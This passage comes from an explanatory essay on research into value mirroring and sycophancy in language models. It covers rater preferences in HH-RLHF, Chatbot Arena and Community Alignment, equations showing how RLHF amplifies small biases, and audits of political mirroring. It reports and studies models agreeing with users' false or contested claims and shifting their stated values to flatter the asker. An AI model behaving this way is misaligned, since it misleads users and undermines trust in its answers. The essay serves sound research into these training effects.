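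Part of the explanation is probably what the tailored messages were compared with. A chatbot with no personal data already argues well, and it can answer the objections a person raises, so even its "generic" conversation is partly tailored. The older experiments often compared two short texts that differed mainly in their theme, so the theme could have a larger effect.

The effect of matching also depends on the kind of information used. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly gave the models people's opinions, reasons and demographics, which reveal their moral values only indirectly. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that matching messages to demographics or to beliefs about risk usually has an effect below .10, about half the average for matching to motivations. The moral-reframing instruction may also have failed because discussing values left less room in the reply for the facts that persuaded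 people most.

The AI experiments are strong evidence that adding personal details to an already good argument changes opinions very little. They are weaker evidence about matching a message to someone's measured values, so they don't refute value matching. Testing it still requires a large experiment that compares matched conversations with a generic one. The experiments also provide little evidence about how much less persuasive a message becomes when it clashes with someone's values, because messages generated to persuade people are unlikely to offend them.

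An AI answer is usually longer and more informative than the messages used in laboratory studies, which should weaken the effect of its moral language. But a rater who skims the answer without checking its facts may have little besides that language to judge it by.

### Judging the message itself

The .20 average does not measure approval of the message. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues defined attitudes as people's views of the object or behaviour that the message promoted, and explicitly excluded their views of the message or its source. People can disagree with an argument they think is excellent, or give money to a charity whose appeal they found clumsy.

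Ratings of a message seem to change more easily than opinions on the issue. In the military experiment, liberals rated the fairness article 0.93 points more persuasive than the loyalty article on a five-point scale, while their support for military spending differed by 0.52. In *Green and Good?*, a mismatch lowered ratings of two messages without changing policy views. This makes sense because people may have held an opinion on military spending for years, but they have no earlier opinion of an article they have just read. A rater seeing a memo for the first time also has no earlier opinion of it.

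The best AI experiment on this question, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), measured donations as well as ratings. It showed each participant six short social media posts from cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people. Each post was either generic, matched to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or written for a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post intended for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants could like or dislike each post, rated how persuasive it was, and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. They did not know who had written the posts or that any were personalised.

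In the second experiment, 642 participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts on a seven-point scale. Generic posts averaged 4.94, personalised posts 4.93, and posts written for the wrong kind of person 4.55. Likes followed the same pattern, as did both measures in the first experiment, which had 658 participants. Matching posts to the reader therefore did not increase approval, although mismatching them reduced it. The mismatched posts were also written for the wrong age and gender, so values may explain only part of the drop.

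When people wrote the posts, participants did like the personalised ones a little more than the generic ones in both experiments, though they didn't rate them as more persuasive. GPT-4.5's generic posts may already have been warm and broad enough to suit nearly everyone, leaving personalisation little to add.

Donations didn't follow the ratings. In the second experiment, participants did not rate personalised posts as more persuasive than generic ones, yet personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, counting human and AI posts together. In the first experiment, personalised posts had no significant advantage in donations. The stakes were tiny, but the mismatch between ratings and donations is a reason not to use either approval or behaviour change as a substitute for the other.

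People's trust in a persuader can also change without a matching change in their behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* describes charity conversations in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on donations. A developer who trained a model on trust ratings could therefore reward a style of speaking that doesn't affect the outcome they care about.

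People's judgement may also depend on whether they know a message was tailored to them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research in which users often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside chatbot answers. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, users trusted it less and found it more intrusive. Raters may be similarly suspicious of an answer if they know that someone tailored it to their values. But if a model learned its moral language from approval, there is no deliberate tailoring to disclose, and the volunteer would see only a thoughtful memo.

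These experiments measured whether people found a message convincing or likeable. None of the messages, including the military article and the charity posts, contained a planted error, so a reader who preferred the version that suited her values hadn't necessarily made a mistake. A study of exploitation would need to give people with known values two versions of a flawed text, only one of them matched to those values, and count how many notice the flaw in each.

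## Do raters prefer answers that share their own values?

On average, raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the person who asked the question. It is harder to tell whether they prefer answers that share their own values, because most large collections of ratings contain little or no information about the rater's beliefs unless the rater also asked the question.

In an influential early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) labelled answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with features such as whether they matched the user's beliefs, then used a regression to see which features predicted raters' choices. As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This suggested a simple explanation of sycophancy,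 that models learn to agree with users because raters reward agreement.

But agreement is often the right response, and raters should prefer it when the user is correct. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether raters also prefer agreement when the user is wrong.

### How much do raters reward agreement?

The researchers drew up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept about 42,000 in which the user made at least one claim. A language model labelled the validity of each claim, then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation, with neutral replies in the middle.

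To check the grader, three of the authors judged 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a claim that should have been corrected. The grader matched their majority verdict 92% of the time. In all 24 of its errors, it flagged agreement that the majority thought was acceptable.

In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The two answers tied in the remaining pairs. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, where about 70% of pairs tied. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

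The margins also depended on what kind of claim the user had made. Here they are in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

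On moral questions, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.7 points when the user's claim was contested, but by only 3.4 when it was invalid. If they simply liked agreement, the margin should be about the same whether or not the user was right, so they were more discerning than that. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose to 23.4 points on invalid moral claims, where a good answer would disagree. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

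Even so, these preferences add up to only a little extra sycophancy. In 10.9% of Arena pairs, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately, compared with 8.8% where only the other answer did. The gap was similar in HH-RLHF and close to zero in Community Alignment. Raters in all three datasets also tended to avoid answers that wrongly challenged a user, so their preference for agreeable answers partly reflects a reasonable dislike of needless correction. An earlier study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets.

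These margins are not adjusted for other differences between the answers. In Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different models, so voters may have picked some agreeable answers because a better model wrote them. The choice of grader matters less for the overall result, since the margins were also positive in all three datasets when two other language models did the grading. But any two graders gave the same verdict, including ties, on which answer was more agreeable in only 54 to 61% of pairs, so the overall margins are more reliable than any single cell in the table.

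### When the asker is also the rater

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months. The tenant, whose daughter fell ill, plans to wreck the landlord's online ratings by posting from several accounts. On Chatbot Arena, the tenant would choose between an answer that backs the plan and one that points out that the reviews would be fake. A stranger comparing the same two answers would have no plan to defend.

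Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer the answer that backs the plan. That answer may seem kinder to the user, whatever the rater believes. Or the rater may share the user's view and prefer the answer that matches it, which they call self-agreement. If self-agreement matters much, the bias should be strongest in author-coupled rating, where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than rating by independent people.

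To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose raters pick the answer matching their own belief 60% of the time, and 20% of people hold a certain false belief. With author-coupled rating, every rater who sincerely stated the belief also holds it, so the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time. With independent raters, only 20% share the belief, so the agreeing answer wins 44% of the time (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40%) and the ratings favour correcting the user. But if 80% of people held the belief, the agreeing answer would still win 56% of the time with independent raters.

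Separating the two roles should therefore work much better against unusual mistakes than against popular ones. It would also do little about raters who favour agreement out of kindness, since strangers can be kind too. Which mistakes are popular depends on who the raters are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the roughly 169,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF came from only 115 people, or about 1,500 each. A belief common among those 115 could heavily affect the data, even if it was rare elsewhere.

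The results from the three datasets don't fit the conjecture neatly. Chatbot Arena is author-coupled, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF's workers as only playing the user's part, yet HH-RLHF has the larger overall margin.

The Arena data fit the conjecture better on moral claims, where the margins are larger, and on claims where a mistake could do serious harm. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps Arena voters cared more about being right when the claim was important to them, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers became more careful. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast.

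Community Alignment could provide a better test, because its annotators first rated answers to prompts that the researchers had prepared and later rated answers to their own. Only the opening messages allow a clean comparison, since the annotators wrote every later message in both cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed two subsets of this data, but neither separates prepared prompts from self-written ones. The English-only subset's margin of 0.7 points suggests that language isn't why Community Alignment's margin is so small. The other subset contains only US annotators, whose margins varied widely between kinds of claim.

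The two kinds of opening message would still be hard to compare because they cover different subjects. Zhang and colleagues kept politics, health and several other sensitive topics out of the prepared prompts, but invited annotators to write about topics such as religion, family and politics. If raters favoured agreement more on their own prompts, the subject could be the reason. A better experiment would show the prompt's author and a stranger the same prompt and the same two answers, and also ask the stranger what they believe about the claim.

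### What is known about raters' own values?

Community Alignment explicitly asks annotators to rank answers by how well they fit the annotators' own preferences, values and interests. Its instructions tell them to rely on their own opinion: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." An answer that wins because it shares an annotator's values therefore hasn't exploited anything. But a developer who later treated these rankings as a measure of general quality would be rewarding models for sharing the annotators' values.

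The instructions may also help explain why Community Alignment's margin is so small. An annotator who judges by her own values has no special reason to favor a claim that someone else wrote into the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers were selected to express different values, for example one more traditional, one more secular and one balanced. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

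When people didn't pick the ordinary answer, their choices varied a great deal within every country. Most people averaged near the balanced position, but many leaned clearly to one side. This shows that people differ in the values they want in an answer, but we can't tell from it whether they want their own, because the researchers inferred each person's preferences from these same choices.

One comparison between countries suggests that people's values may have only a weak effect on such choices. Countries differ considerably on these value dimensions in the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, abortion and national pride. But in Zhang and colleagues' survey, the pattern of choices looked much the same in all five countries. They suspect this is because the requests were so ordinary. Someone's views on religion may have little to do with how they want an email worded,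 even if those views matter a lot when the question is about abortion.

On the other hand, raters can only choose from the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models. A rater with traditional values would rarely have had one to choose. Ratings of answers drawn this way could therefore hide a preference that a wider choice would reveal. For Community Alignment, the researchers asked the model to write several answers at once that expressed diverse values, which raised the figure to 60% in their tests.

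More direct evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their judgements comes from content moderation. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups of people, such as two religions. The workers said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

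Age, politics and education all predicted the answers:

- Workers aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of younger workers of accepting unequal treatment.
- Workers whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree.
- Political independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats.

These differences are modest. For example, if 30% of Democrats accepted unequal treatment of a pair, about 26% of independents would. The differences between Republicans and Democrats, and those by race or gender, were not statistically significant.

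Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict fairness judgements, using data from one demographic group at a time. The choice of group changed how the classifiers behaved, but a classifier trained on one group usually predicted that group's judgements no better than a classifier trained on another group did. So the make-up of a rating pool can affect a model without making it closely match the judgements of the people in that pool.

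This study is evidence about fairness judgements, not about how people rate AI answers. A direct test would have people with known politics score the quality of AI answers, each written in a left-leaning and a right-leaning version with the same facts.

The military-spending experiment comes closest to this design, but its two articles gave different reasons, and liberals rated how persuasive the articles were. A rater judging accuracy might pay less attention to the moral language.

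The political makeup of the rating pool also affects the results. Of the 672 US annotators in Community Alignment, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. If both groups had an equally strong preference for answers that matched their own politics, the left-leaning group would still influence the average ratings more. A developer who looked only at those averages would see a preference for left-leaning answers and could mistake it for a difference in quality.

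### Do ratings express stable values at all?

Some ratings may not express real preferences, although we have assumed so far that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used to train AI models may be answers of this kind. Other ratings may reflect preferences that raters form on the spot from whatever stands out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably sound when one answer is clearly better than the other. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where we would also expect raters' values to matter most.

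In two datasets of ratings, inconsistent raters tended to push the results in a particular direction rather than only adding random noise. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of these reversals may have another cause, since close votes reverse easily when a panel shrinks and the more consistent raters may have held different values from the rest.

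Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page displayed an answer as the one they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants explicitly objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and the other 91% counted as undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps.

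One participant picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

People probably noticed more than the 91% figure suggests. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen. Yet 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people also justified the swapped answer with reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have partly remembered it.

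The experiment shows that people's explanations for their choices can be unreliable. The food-bank volunteer could sincerely give a reason for preferring the warmer memo that played no part in her choice, so asking her may not reveal whether her values influenced her. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose differently if they saw the pair again, because the swap came after the participant had chosen. An ordinary rating platform would already have recorded the real choice by then.

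Wu's participants made the same choice as HH-RLHF's original raters only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This result is more worrying for the ratings themselves. It could mean that many choices were close to random, or that the two groups had different but stable preferences. We can't tell which from this figure.

People may hold their moral views more firmly than a preference between two chatbot answers. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, participants immediately noticed 33 to 50% of swaps involving moral or political attitudes. That rate is still low, but it is several times the 9% for AI answers. Ratings that depend on strong moral views may therefore be among the more stable ones.

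Purely random ratings would be useless for training, but they also couldn't lead a model to mirror anyone's values, because random errors don't favour one side. Training can also work despite a fair amount of noise. Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected labels in the data for two reward models. Swapping about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. Swapping labels on the closest calls did much more damage than swapping the same number of clear ones.

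Preferences that people form on the spot are a bigger concern. If the volunteer has no settled idea of what makes a good memo, she may judge by whatever catches her attention, and a child going without dinner is more striking than a missing zero. Other raters may react to the same sentence in the same way, which would bias their ratings in one direction, and collecting more ratings would not cancel the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' choices in the same direction, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

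Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters give the same answer when an item is repeated, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order. If the volunteer picked the warm memo today and the flat one next month, we could learn little about her values from either choice. If she picked the warm one every time, her preference would probably be real. But a consistent rater may still be judging something other than what the developer intended, since one person can take "helpful" to mean informative and another can take it to mean supportive.

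## How can training turn a small preference into systematic mirroring?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a pattern in nearly every answer, because it multiplies the odds of whatever raters favour. If answers that agree with the user win 55% of comparisons, strong optimisation can produce a model that agrees 88% of the time. Shapira and colleagues derived the equations for agreement with a user's false belief, but the same equations apply to any other feature of an answer, including its moral language.

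### From choices to rewards

The first step is to turn raters' choices into scores. Developers usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward. The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a larger gap brings the higher-reward answer's chance closer to 100%. We can also calculate the reward gap from the win rate. If A wins a share p of comparisons, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A 55% win rate gives a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

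### From rewards to behaviour

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and its policy before RLHF is the base policy. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is 1/β (beta) times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy is from the base policy. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so β represents optimisation pressure.

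This problem has an exact solution:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. π_base(y | x) and π_β(y | x) are the probabilities that the model gives that answer before and after training. Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the answers that the base model could already give. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, training multiplies the odds of giving the first instead of the second by e^(βd).

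Suppose that the base model agrees with the user half the time and that agreeing answers win 55% of comparisons against corrections. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections have another. The reward gap is then 0.20, so the trained model agrees about 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. The table gives the results for other preferences.

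| Comparisons won by agreeing answers | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 59% | 86% | 97% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The 52% and 59% rows match the preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in real ratings, excluding ties. But the table doesn't predict how training on those ratings would affect a model, because in many cases the user was right.

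These values of β are realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use settings equivalent to a β of 10 to 100. (The paper defines β as the reciprocal of ours, so it gives the range as 0.01 to 0.1.) At β = 100, even the 52% preference would lead the model to agree 99.97% of the time.

With no penalty, any majority among raters is enough to make a reward-maximising model always give the preferred answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of two answers that raters prefer 51% and 49% of the time, where such a model would always give the first. The paper proposes a different penalty that makes the model give each answer as often as raters prefer it, and Slocum and colleagues propose another method for limiting the exaggeration.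 Both could stop training from enlarging a bias, but the model would still learn the raters' original bias.

### When the raters have different values

The effect on mirroring depends on whether the prompt reveals who is rating. Suppose 70% of raters hold one set of values, P, and 30% hold another, C. Each rater picks the answer written in the language of their own values 80% of the time. As before, the base model uses each style half the time, and all answers in the same style receive the same reward for a given prompt.

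If nothing in the prompt reveals the rater's values, the reward model can only learn the average preference. P-styled answers win 62% of comparisons (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), so the reward gap is about 0.49. At β = 5, the model drifts towards the majority's values, and about 92% of all answers are P-styled. Only about 8% are in the style of raters with values C, who make up 30% of the pool.

Now suppose the prompt does reveal the rater's values, as it might if the asker mentions her politics and then rates the answers herself. The reward model can learn to score P-styled answers about 1.39 higher when the cue indicates P, and C-styled answers higher by the same amount when it indicates C. At β = 5, 99.9% of answers then match their rater's values, so the same people, with the same preferences, have trained the model to adapt to each of them.

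A cue about the asker doesn't have this effect if independent raters judge the answers by their own values. P-styled answers would still win 62% of comparisons on prompts written by people with values C, and 92% of the answers those people received would be P-styled.

With more than two styles, the model may learn a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training combines the preferences of raters with hidden differences using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate. Reinero and colleagues found that care was the top value on both political sides, so language about care could do well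 under this rule.

Developers can also exaggerate the majority's lead before training begins. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison and treat any disagreement as noise. If three randomly chosen raters from the example judged each pair, P-styled answers would win about 68% of comparisons instead of 62%. At β = 5, this would raise the share of P-styled answers from 92% to 98%.

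This can happen even if the favoured style is no better. Suppose a warm bus memo beats an otherwise identical flat one 62% of the time, but a memo with the right total beats one with the wrong total only 52% of the time, because few raters do the multiplication. Suppose also that the two rewards add, and that the base model's memos are warm half the time and correct half the time, independently. Training at β = 5 would make 92% of the memos warm but only 60% of them correct.

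### When does a behaviour grow?

Real answers of the same style differ in reward, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g(x, y) measure a behaviour in an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the average of g by

Cov(g(x, y), e^(β r(x, y))) / Z(x)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. It is calculated over the answers that the base model already gives. A behaviour therefore grows exactly when the answers that show it tend to have a higher weight, e^(βr), whether or not the behaviour is the reason for their high reward.

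For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the share of base answers that show the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. When β is small, the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of the answers that show the behaviour minus the average reward of the rest.

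A model that almost always or almost never agrees changes little, because the factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100%. With a reward gap of 0.20 and β = 5, a model that agrees 50% of the time rises to 73%, but one that agrees 1% of the time rises only to 2.7%. Reweighting can't create a behaviour that the base model never shows.

Certainty protects a model much less when the gap is large. With a gap of 1.39 and β = 5, a model that starts at 1% reaches 91%. Training may also be able to increase value mirroring more than agreement with factual errors, because a model can be nearly certain that muscle doesn't turn into fat, but it can usually justify a bus pass in terms of several different moral values.

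The mean reward gap can also favor one kind of answer when raters more often choose the other. Rewards follow the logarithm of the odds, which has no limit as a win rate approaches 0 or 100%, so rare strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 55% of the time, while the other 5% are so offensive that they win only 0.5% of the time. Agreeing answers still win about 52% of all comparisons. But if corrections have a reward of 0, most agreeing answers have a reward of 0.20 and the offensive ones have −5.29, for an average of −0.07. Very weak training would therefore make the model agree less.

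This effect disappears under stronger optimisation. At β = 5, training almost eliminates the offensive answers but makes other agreeing answers more common, and agreement rises from 50% to 72%. Shapira and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, in which a few corrections have extremely high rewards. Weak optimisation increases agreement there, while strong optimisation favours those corrections. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average ones.

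### How well do the predictions hold up?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

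Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, so optimisation should make a model more truthful there. The overall effect also depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how often the model agreed to begin with. Some of the measured preference may be for tone, because the two sets of instructions could have changed the style of the answers as well as their verdict, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

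*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used opinion questions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o wrote matched pairs of answers, one more sycophantic than the other. Human judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and four reward models did so at a similar rate, but the reward models often disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs. An average close to 50% can therefore hide strong preferences in both directions on particular prompts.

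Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour under best-of-N selection, where N, the number of answers drawn, takes the place of β. Let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selection changes the average of g by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). With N = 16, selection makes an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

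Best-of-N selection depends only on how answers rank, so even a tiny reward gap can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scored slightly above every correction, picking the best of sixteen answers from a model that agrees half the time would select an agreeing answer 99.998% of the time. In practice the rewards of the two groups overlap, which weakens the effect.

The researchers split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then drew new answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second, as predicted. Because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, the result shows that the gaps carry over to another model's answers, but not that human raters caused them. A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before it, but this single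 pair is weak evidence about the cause.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tracked the covariance during training in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They point out that the rule is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run.

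Some of the models learned to follow the suggestion instead of doing the sum. When suggestions were right half the time in training, one run in three followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two runs in three did. With less reliable suggestions, or none, the effect stayed near zero. The covariances, added up over training, matched the measured change to within 0.016 on a scale where 1 means following every wrong suggestion.

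Agreement grew in this experiment because it often went together with being right, even though the reward never favoured agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that human ratings could have a similar effect, because if users are usually right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may learn to agree more generally. Moral language could spread in the same way if the answers that raters prefer for their accuracy also contain more of it.

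The covariance rule explains a change better than it forecasts one. Soubki and colleagues could calculate it only with the model's probabilities after each training step, and runs with equally reliable suggestions could still end very differently.

### What does the theory leave out?

The formula for the trained policy assumes perfect optimisation, which real training may not reach. In one experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 1,000 training steps with scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced only about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played down those values. The percentages in the worked examples therefore illustrate how amplification works and are not estimates for real models.

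The theory also assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. A real reward model scores millions of possible answers with one set of parameters, so its scores can misrepresent what raters wanted. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank an answer that every rater rejected above the one they all preferred. This can happen because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get that one wrong.

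Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of its values may come from that model rather than from its raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models keep some of the original model's leanings. They compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical ratings. In the example with values P and C, a developer who found a reward gap of 0.49 couldn't assume that the raters had produced all of it.

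Shapira and colleagues take the base policy as given, so their theory doesn't explain how often a model mirrors people before approval training starts. The model may already mirror people often by then. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three openly documented models were, on average, about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training.

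## Do today's models mirror the values of the people they talk to?

Today's models do mirror the values of the people they talk to, though much less uniformly than the worked examples on training suggest. They shift the values they express towards the asker's, and on contested political questions the shift is sometimes large enough to reverse the answer. How far they shift depends on the model, the kind of cue, and whether the model has to choose from fixed options. No study covered here measured whether people approved of an answer more because it mirrored their values.

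### Mirroring in ordinary conversations

The largest observational study is Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement as well as facts. A Claude model then labelled the user's values and Claude's values in each conversation. It labelled a user's values only if the user stated them, but it could also infer Claude's values from what Claude recommended. The researchers counted a conversation as mirroring when the same label, such as "clarity", was applied to both the user and Claude.

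Claude mirrored a user's value in 20.1% of the conversations where it supported the user's values, 15.3% of those where it reframed them, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. The labels probably produce some of this pattern, since a reply that repeats a user's value is more likely to count as supportive. But when users valued deception, mostly while trying to get around Claude's safeguards, it tended to respond with honesty and harm prevention instead of repeating their value.

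The values Claude mirrored most were mainly about good work and care. When a user mentioned professionalism, Claude expressed it too in 69.1% of conversations, compared with 22.9% overall. The rates were similar for self-compassion (68.2%), objectivity (62.6%), patient autonomy (60.7%) and academic integrity (60.5%). Claude mirrored authenticity, the value users stated most often, in about 43% of the conversations where they stated it, but expressed it in only 6% of conversations overall.

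Most of this mirroring looks like good service, since someone who asks for a professional cover letter should get one. The task alone can also produce a match. A person drafting a hospital consent form is likely to mention patient autonomy, and so is any competent reply. To tell whether the model was adapting to the person or just doing the task, the researchers would have needed its reply to the same request without the stated value, which real conversations don't provide.

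### The same question from different people

Audits can make that comparison because the researchers write the prompts. For their POLI-SHIFT test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote matched questions about politics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One pair is about whether the UK should give military assistance to Ukraine. One version refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Models either rated their agreement on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words of free text, which three AI judges placed on the same scale.

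The 16.9% rate at which open-weight models switched sides is the average of two quite different rates, 24.0% on the fixed scale and 9.8% in free text. For closed models, the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%, averaging 4.2%. The free-text rates also depend on the judge. The open-weight rate would have been 20.5% using one judge alone, but about 8% using any one of the others. Random variation can't explain the result, though, because across all ten models, 7.2% of free-text pairs switched in the direction of the wording and only 0.3% switched the other way.

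The researchers also put a short biography before an ordinary survey question. In one example, a Black man in his 40s asks whether the United States should give military assistance to Israel, and the two versions differ only in whether he calls himself liberal or conservative. Averaged over many questions and biographies, changing that word moved answers on the five-point scale by anywhere from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

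A user's identity and opinions usually go together. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated them in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items, using prompts that included a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion about the item, both or neither. AI judges then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

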